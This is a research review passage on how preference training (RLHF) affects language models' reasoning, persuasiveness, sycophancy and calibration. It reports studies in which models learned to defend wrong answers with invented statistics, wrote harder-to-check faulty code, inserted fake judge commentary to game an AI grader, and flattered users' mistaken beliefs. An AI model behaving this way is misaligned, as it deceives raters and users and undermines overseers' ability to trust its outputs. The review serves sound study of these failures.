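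Other evidence suggests that brevity isn't the whole explanation. The next training stage, on exact instructions, cut the length of the reasoning by another 20%, and accuracy fell by half a point. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to the missing control because it used preference training to shorten outputs. Length fell by at least 46% on every mathematics test, while accuracy stayed about the same on most and fell slightly on a few. Halving the length of a model's reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Shorter reasoning could still help a model that often reaches its output limit before finishing, so it remains unclear how much brevity contributed to NVIDIA's result.

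### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

In the NVIDIA runs, the reward model normally received only the final answer. The Korean company NAVER made the same choice for *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a model that can also answer with or without reasoning. NAVER says that leaving the thinking unscored lets the model develop its own way of reasoning. RLHF can still change the reasoning, because the answer depends on the thoughts the model writes first.

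Call the question *x*, the thinking *z* and the answer *y*. The reward *r(x, y)* ignores *z*, but the algorithm adjusts the probability of everything the model wrote, including *z*. A line of thinking in effect earns the average reward of the answers that follow it:

$$R(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose a good answer gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets 0. If careful thinking leads to a good answer 80% of the time and hasty thinking 60% of the time, careful thinking gets 0.2 more reward on average, so training makes it more common. If both lead to a good answer 95% of the time, their average rewards are equal and training favours neither.

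Hasty thinking often gets a reward of 1 and careful thinking sometimes gets 0, so a single answer is weak evidence of which is better. It takes about 40 answers of each kind for a difference of 0.2 in average reward to be twice its standard error. NVIDIA sampled eight answers to each prompt, so a preference for careful thinking could emerge only across many prompts.

How well the reward model judges answers also limits what training can teach a model about thinking. If the reward model can't distinguish a sound argument from a fluent one, careful and hasty thinking get the same reward. If it gives higher scores for a confident tone, training will reinforce thinking about how to sound confident. Experiments on persuasion test this risk more directly. On a conceptual question, a model that thinks of the strongest objection may get credit for including it in the answer. If the model also works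 out a good reply but leaves both out of the answer, that work gets no reward.

One part of NVIDIA's reward did depend on the thinking. If the prompt was in English and the thinking or the answer contained text in another language, the response got a score far below any other in its batch. This rule makes the reasoning easier to read, but it doesn't test whether any of the steps are correct.

A further experiment suggests that selecting good lines of thinking may not be the only way RLHF improves reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained their dual-mode model in three ways: always with reasoning, never with it, or with it in half the samples. The mixed version did best overall on mathematics, code and chat, even though all the tests used the reasoning mode. The samples without reasoning contained no thinking to select, but they may have helped by directly teaching the model what a good answer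 contains, which it could then use when it reasoned. Wang and colleagues describe the result as transfer between the two modes, but they didn't test how it happens.

### Slips, and the order of training

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* reports that when NAVER applied RLHF after RLVR, the reasoning that RLVR had improved appeared to get slightly worse. It adds that other reasoning models, such as Qwen3, showed a similar pattern. NAVER solved the problem by mixing the two kinds of training in every batch, and reports that this kept the gains from both. The preferences used for RLHF came from expert raters and from the scores of in-house judge models.

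This fits the NVIDIA result if RLHF mostly improves how a model uses the abilities it already has. A model has a lot of room for that improvement right after supervised fine-tuning. After RLVR, it may already reason nearly as well as it can, so a reward that doesn't depend on whether its mathematics is correct has more room to harm its reasoning than to improve it.

A simpler explanation is the penalty for drifting. NAVER measured drift from the fine-tuned model as it was before RLVR, so during RLHF the penalty pulled the model back towards that state, whatever the raters preferred. Measuring drift from the RLVR model instead would show which explanation is right. NVIDIA used no such penalty in its main runs.

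*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes an earlier NVIDIA model family in which two rounds of RLHF raised a 49-billion-parameter model's ArenaHard score from 69.1 to 88.1. The developers report that scores also improved on every other benchmark they used except IFEval. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, code or science, so the developers speculated that RLHF helps a model "better utilize its existing knowledge and skills".

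The published scores only weakly support this guess. They compare the fine-tuned model with the final one, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on exact instructions. With reasoning on, the AIME 2025 score rose from 50 to 60, a gain of three problems out of 30. The MATH500 score fell from 76.8 to 74.0 with reasoning off.

The smallest model in the family gives a cleaner comparison, because it went through only preference training after fine-tuning. This training was meant to improve its control over when to reason and its ability to follow instructions. Its IFEval score rose from 69.9 to 79.3. With reasoning on, its MATH500 score rose by one point, and its scores on two AIME tests fell by 1.2 and 4.5 points. One of those tests had only 15 problems, so the mathematics results amount to roughly no change. Preference training therefore does not automatically improve reasoning,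 and whether it does may depend on which faults the preferences correct.

### The view that preference training is only style

In 2023, many researchers thought training of this kind changed little besides style. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost everything it knows and can do from its original training text, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Later that year, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions word by word. The two made nearly the same predictions at most positions, and most of the differences were in stylistic words, such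 as those used in transitions and safety warnings.

Neither result shows that training affects only style. LIMA measured success by people's preferences, which reflect both style and reasoning. Counting changed words also gives little weight to rare but important changes. A model that adds "this fails when *n* is 2" to a long derivation has changed only a few words, but they may determine whether the result is right.

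The later results from NVIDIA and from Yin and colleagues, whose chat-trained model made fewer reasoning errors in mathematics, contradict the hypothesis's claim that only style changes. They don't refute its other claim, that the ability came from earlier training.

Length bias was the other main reason for suspicion. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reported that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured benefit of RLHF. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF on Qwen3 models with a recent open reward model improved performance but still made the answers substantially longer. The paper proposes a rescaled reward to prevent this.

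The NVIDIA experiments suggest that weaker reward models are more prone to this. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward largely by making outputs longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The scores below show the effect of ArenaHard's optional style correction. The first three rows use the same starting model, but the last uses a stronger one, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

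| Reward model and training method | Steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style corrected | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, basic method | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B, with one stabilising change | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B, with two stabilising changes | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B, no stabilising changes | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

Between the second and third rows, the chat score rose by 2 points while the corrected score and the mathematics score both fell. These differences are small and come from single runs, but they are what one would expect if the extra training mostly improved style. With the large reward model, the correction removed less than 2 points from a score that had risen by about 20, so length and formatting explain little of that rise. But as in the chat tests by Yin and colleagues, a confident tone may still have influenced the model that judged the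 answers.

The third reason for doubt was diminishing returns. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. Using a 32-billion-parameter reward model and four sampled answers per prompt improved the smallest model's score from 48.2 to 53.5 on MATH and from 27.8 to 32.6 on GPQA, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 70.4. Sampling 16 answers instead of four raised the average across five tests by only 0.1.

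The team had over 200,000 prompts, but accuracy levelled off early in training while the reward kept climbing. Larger models also gained less. With the same reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% at 9 billion parameters to 1.9% at 200 billion.

This experiment is a poor test of human preferences alone, because the reward model was also trained on labels marking math and code answers as right or wrong. It also predates models like R1 that reason at length. The NVIDIA figures partly fit the same pattern. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more on AIME 2025 than the 14-billion-parameter one, but on LiveCodeBench v6 both made about a quarter fewer errors. A stronger model may gain less simply because it has fewer errors to correct, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

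### A measurement on conceptual arguments

Mathematics and code are convenient tests, but it is harder to tell whether preference training improves arguments about questions with no answer key. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few before-and-after measurements on LMCA, the expert-rated dataset of critiques, but this measurement does not test preference training.

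The researchers wanted models that avoid large gambles with their own resources. They wrote a short description of such a character, called a constitution, and gave it to a frozen copy of the model, the teacher. They then used distillation to train a student copy to answer as the teacher would, without seeing the description. People didn't compare any answers for this training. The study also includes direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but only as a rival method for teaching risk aversion. Its 600 pairs rewarded the choice that fitted a mathematical formula for risk aversion, not the quality of arguments.

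Training left LMCA performance largely unchanged on all four models, which were Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Knowledge scores also changed little. On one standard test, the average student scored within 1.5 percentage points of its starting model.

The training did change the models' attitudes. On decision theory problems, all four agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, and three agreed more often with its rival, causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes. Their ability to judge critiques stayed about the same. This result fits Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition well, but Dhoot and colleagues had no reason to expect the models to get better at judging critiques, because the training didn't reward it. The result is therefore not evidence against training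 models on good judgments of arguments.

The study does have a control that RLHF experiments could copy. The researchers trained extra students on three other characters, including a mineral enthusiast with no views on risk. If the scores of students trained on this character change as much as those of the risk-averse students, the cause is probably the training process and not the character. In an RLHF experiment, a reward model trained on shuffled labels could serve as a similar control, because any improvement it produced couldn't have come from the raters' judgments.

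### Mostly skills the model already had

For mathematics and code, most of these results fit the explanation that the models learned to use their existing skills better. They wouldn't have solved dozens more programming problems if only the style of their answers had changed. But the NVIDIA training stage contained very little that could have taught them new mathematics. None of its prompts asked for mathematics, so the reward never depended on whether a mathematical solution was right. The habits that carried over from chat must have been more general, such as finishing within the limit, keeping to the question and avoiding repetition.

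Hou and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had the reward model pick the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, which raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests considerably more than training on the same number of answers did. The better answers were already among the model's attempts, and training achieved only part of the possible improvement.

It is harder to rule out that training taught the models new skills than to find evidence that it did. Yin and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem, which is too few to settle the question. The NVIDIA scores are averages over single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the earlier model would have solved the same problems with more attempts. A much larger reward model could also pass on some of its knowledge, at least about the kinds of question it scores.

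The same mechanism might help less with conceptual questions. In philosophy, finishing within 64,000 tokens matters little compared with noticing the most important objection. NVIDIA published its models, data and training recipe, so another group could repeat the RLHF stage and have experts compare arguments from before and after it without knowing which is which.

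## Training experiments: whether models learn to convince rather than to be right

The programming gains at NVIDIA show that preference training can improve the substance of an answer. But it could also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to find if the people rewarding it are like the crowd workers studied by Hosking and colleagues, who missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that models learn to convince people rather than to be right under a standard training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed that paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that faults in the set-up may explain much of the result.

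### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long story and argues for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, it writes a program to solve a stated problem. The researchers compared a fine-tuned model with a copy further trained with reinforcement learning. People judged whether the outputs were correct without knowing which model had written them.

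The raters were better qualified than typical crowd workers. The 35 readers were teachers, writers, editors and college students, and a training round had removed those who agreed blindly with the model. They could read the story but had only three minutes per question, enough for perhaps 700 words. The ten programmers, mostly computer science and electronic engineering students, had about ten minutes and could run their own tests. On 200 of the 250 questions in the main sample, both models were right or both were wrong, so the raters' verdicts could be compared directly.

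Reinforcement learning didn't make the models more accurate. In one of the reading set-ups, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, and guessing would score 50%. But the raters accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Rise | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on the same task | not listed here | 24.1 points | 71% |
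| Reading | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 23.5 points | 76% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 18.3 points | 90% |

The rises are in percentage points, although the paper's abstract writes them as "24.1%" and "18.3%". In relative terms, the rate at which the programmers accepted wrong programs rose by about 60%.

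The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. Both versions made up evidence, but the untrained one often made up something irrelevant or argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained one argued more consistently. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and a rater agreed because of them. Laziness doesn't explain the raters' mistakes, since the readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

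The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program failed at least one of the rater's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the tests in the dataset.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of flaws in the original rewards, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself.

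### What the training code left out

Chandna and colleagues, who wanted to build on the experiment, reproduced the training result for the reading task with general chat preferences, where the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't noticed that the fine-tuned model they published already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

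The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the model, Llama 2, could take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened version still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories did not. It may have misjudged some of these, but it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

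The reward model received even less information: the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. It couldn't check quotations, so it could only score how convincing the argument sounded. A model trained this way mostly has to guess, and inventing a quotation can earn it a higher reward than admitting that the passage doesn't give the answer.

### What the repairs changed

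Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to put more weight on evidence from the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

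According to their appendix, the score rose from 36% to 70%. Since 36% is below chance on questions with two options, many early responses probably contained no usable answer, and the appendix mentions unfinished responses early in training. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its responses. Either way, it ended about 20 points above chance, far better than the original models.

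To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of what the model learned. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not recur.

This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. If that were right, removing the information again should have brought the reward hacking back. The change of model or of instructions must have mattered too, at least in combination, and they didn't test the two separately. They reply that the original finding is fragile in either case, since it disappears with a newer model or with slightly more realistic instructions.

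Their definition also makes this test less informative than it looks. A model that guesses between two answers is right about 50% of the time, and its accuracy can't fall much further unless it prefers wrong answers. If its reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, it may still be learning to argue more persuasively for its guesses. Testing this would require people to judge those arguments, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They reran only one of the three set-ups, because each run took eight large graphics processors about three days.

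### Whether the missing information was a fault or the design

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. Real raters don't have time to check a long article, so a reward model that never sees the article stands in for them. The researchers consider the effect on people unintended because they never asked the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. On the shortened stories, they said that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

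The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Many raters do judge an argument without reading its source, but the judges in the earlier debate research that Wen and colleagues cite had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. A developer who wanted correct answers would also be unlikely to hide the relevant passage from the model. The original paper described its methods as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

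The size of the effect in the reading task is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. But in the human study, a model trained under these conditions did mislead people who could look at the story, and the critics don't dispute that. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how much it happens when paid raters supply the judgments.

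The programming result is more credible, although about a third of the problem statements were cut short and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two easy tests, not from human preferences. The result shows that a model trained against a weak check can produce errors that people also miss, a concern that applies to RLVR as much as to RLHF.

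### When persuasion pays more than accuracy

Both sides can accept that the outcome depends on what the judge is able to check. Suppose a model is right on a share *q* of questions, and the judge accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

$$R = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

A small increase in accuracy raises the reward by *a* − *b* per unit of accuracy. Making wrong answers more convincing raises it by 1 − *q* per unit of *b*.

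If a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training on the judge's approval doesn't reward a model for being right. In an invented example, a model is right half the time and earns a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts. A judge who can read the story accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Raising the model's accuracy by ten percentage points then adds 0.08 to its average reward, while raising the acceptance rate of its wrong answers by ten points adds 0.05. If a judge who can't read the story accepts 75% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy adds only 0.005, but the gain in persuasion still adds 0.05. What the model learns also depends on which change is easier to learn.

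A model that makes few mistakes gains less reward from persuading the judge of wrong answers. At 90% accuracy, the same ten-point rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts adds only 0.01 to the average reward. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that the model usually gets wrong and the judge can't check, which may well include conceptual questions. On these questions, training favours whatever looks best to the judge, as in the theory of Lang and colleagues.

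### A judge that can read everything but misses the errors

Researchers can use math problems to test a judge that has all the relevant text, because they can compare its verdicts on whole solutions with an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution's final answer was correct. Only a comparison run with RLVR used the answer key for rewards. The experiment used no human ratings, so it tests AI feedback rather than human feedback.

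The model's accuracy on held-out math problems first rose to a peak of 72.6%, above the roughly 67% that the judge scored when it solved the problems itself. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less. The model used an authoritative tone, skipped steps, declared problems flawed and inserted commentary written as if it came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained this fake commentary, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

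The judge could read every line, so it failed either because it couldn't recognize the mistakes or because it didn't look for them. Raters need all the relevant material to give good feedback, but that may not be enough once the model is more capable than they are.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. They trained the same model to write a solution and then an objection to it, and the judge read both before deciding. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% from RLVR. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability matters more than the two extra points.

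Showing the judge two solutions side by side didn't help. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the model learned to exploit this sooner than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Ordinary RLHF relies on such comparisons. A human rater might have done better, but the result suggests that showing a judge a second answer is much less useful than having someone critique the first.

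Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers required it to write between 50 and 150 words. They expect a critic to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Telling the critic to be honest made no difference by the end of training, because its reward favoured objections whether or not they were sound. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly compensated for the weaker judge.

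Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that turned out less well. Accuracy improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect the problems were too easy for the model at the start, so it had little left to learn about mathematics.

Even in mathematics, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjects without a clear right answer.

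### Rewards for agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) made the early case that human feedback encourages this sycophancy, analysing comparisons that Anthropic had collected from human raters. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. The raters' preference remained after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

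*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) addresses a question that analysis did not answer, which is when a preference in the data turns into behaviour. Under light optimisation, sycophancy increases if answers that endorse the user's mistake get a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under heavier optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers get the higher average reward.

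Training amplifies even a small reward gap in favor of agreeing with a mistake. Suppose answers that agree with the mistake all score 0.2 higher than answers that correct it, which corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answers 55% of the time. With β = 0.1 in the standard objective, a model that agreed in 10% of its answers before training would agree in about 45% afterward. A model that agreed only once in a thousand answers would still agree less than 1% of the time. A model with firm knowledge of the subject is therefore much less vulnerable, but few models start out firmly committed to one answer on conceptual questions.

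Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other cases the user challenged a first answer and asked whether the model was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

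The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Overall, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The same reward model can therefore teach a language model to correct users on most questions and flatter them on the rest. An average over all questions would hide this, though users did notice the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

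The experiment measured reward models directly, so it can't show whether the raters behind them wanted to please the user or shared the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are the biggest problem when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, and that independent raters would help, but they haven't tested this. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model endorses a false belief, and prove that the right penalty would stop sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, and a model could learn to exploit a detector's errors just as it exploits a reward model's.

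It also requires knowing that the user is wrong. On a conceptual question, researchers could instead give the model the same argument twice, once from a user who accepts its conclusion and once from a user who rejects it. If the model's assessment changes to match the user's view, something other than the argument is affecting it. Researchers could also hide the user's opinion from raters, which would give them less reason to reward agreement.

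## Training experiments: what human feedback does to calibration

A model that usually gives the right answer can still mislead people about how far to trust it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early, much-cited sign that post-training can cause this. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, A to D. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large.

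GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so it had not lost the knowledge behind its answers. But post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the model before and after can't show how much of the change in calibration came from human feedback.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the calibration of three open models from one family: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that base training and supervised fine-tuning, unlike preference training, use a proper scoring rule, a measure on which a forecaster does best by giving its real probabilities. That explanation applies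 to preference training in general, whether people or models supply the preferences.

### Two ways to read a model's confidence

The standard RLHF objective multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and this alone can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and A is right on 70% of such questions. If A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, training with β = 0.1 raises A's share to about 95%. A is still right on only 70% of these questions, so anyone who reads the model's confidence from its probabilities will overestimate how often A is right.

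People can also ask the model how sure it is. A reply such as "about 70%" is part of the text the model writes, and training directly pushes that number up or down only if the reward favours some statements of confidence over others. The model's probabilities and its stated confidence can therefore change separately. A preference for answer A over answer B sharpens the probabilities but may leave the stated number unchanged, while a preference for a confident tone can inflate the number without changing the answer.

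Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two measures on five models trained with human feedback. They estimated each model's probability by sampling ten answers and counting how often the commonest one came up. Then they asked for an answer and a probability together. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better:

| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
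|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The margin was largest on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and smaller on SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Asking for several candidate answers first often improved calibration a lot. With four guesses, GPT-4's calibration error on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Asking for a chain of thought did not help.

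Some of the improvement is less useful than it looks. Llama 2's calibration error on TriviaQA halved, but after Tian and colleagues rescaled both sets of confidences to fit the data as well as possible, its Brier score worsened from 0.156 to 0.186. Its stated confidences were closer to the right level on average but separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well.

The study also offers only limited support for RLHF, because Tian and colleagues compared two measures of the same trained models' confidence, not stated confidence before and after human feedback. They did compare token probabilities before and after RLHF in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that RLHF generally made calibration worse.

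### Reward models that prefer a higher number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two open models before and after preference training. They asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after every answer to a set of common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before preference training but bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

To find out why, they tested reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. When the two answers differed only in that number, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher number, even if the answer was bad. When the better answer had a confidence of 0 to 3 and the worse one had 7 to 10, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they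 had without the line.

Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have learned this tendency from something else in the text, probably the way answers express doubt in ordinary words.

### Whether raters mark doubt down

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of doubt and certainty in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with phrases such as "I'm certain". Raters slightly preferred plain statements to explicitly certain ones.

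Human feedback can make a model seem more confident to readers just by penalizing expressions of doubt. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain. Removing "I think" from an answer therefore has about the same effect on readers as adding "I'm sure".

The preference data don't control for quality, so hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. In a separate test by the same researchers, nine models answered multiple-choice questions, and their hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for their confident ones. Raters who preferred correct answers would therefore have marked down hedged ones too. Hosking and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people penalize caution itself, because their crowd workers gave the lowest quality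 scores to cautious answers even though these contained fewer errors.

The reward model's bias against hedged replies was far larger than the raters'. Zhou and colleagues had the model score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies marked as certain 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but the data show only a mild preference. Short trivia answers are unlike much of the training data, so the reward model may have been extrapolating badly.

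A newer test holds the answer fixed, so differences in answer quality can't affect the comparison. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions with a known solution. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, even though doubt was warranted.

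The bias against hedging was fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward models' internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and took the average difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed that component before the reward model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. The models had apparently already contained some information about their own reliability, which the general bias against hedging had masked.

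### Two repairs to the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Both use existing preference data and need no answer key.

PPO-M changes the reward model. It starts from ordinary preference data and makes two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. An existing reward model then gets extra training to give the preferred answer a higher reward when it comes with high confidence, and the rejected answer a higher reward when it comes with low confidence. If *y₊* is the preferred answer, *y₋* the rejected one, and *h* and *l* the high and low scores, training minimises the average of

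$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_+,h) - r(y_+,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_-,l) - r(y_-,h)\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The repaired reward model then replaces the old one in training.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. The algorithm removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and compares that score *r̂* with a running average *r̄* of recent scores. With the confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

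$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 when its stated confidence is 90% and 1.3 when it is 30%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.7 at 30%.

Leng and colleagues tested both on six datasets. They also ran an informative control, in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score but the reward model stayed as it was. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, without a chain of thought:

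| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 41.1% | 0.461 | 87% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 46.5% | 0.425 | 89% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 100% | 44.1% | 0.548 | 99% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 47.0% | 0.399 | 87% |
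| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 82% | 44.6% | 0.349 | 79% |

The implied confidence is accuracy plus calibration error. It equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average.

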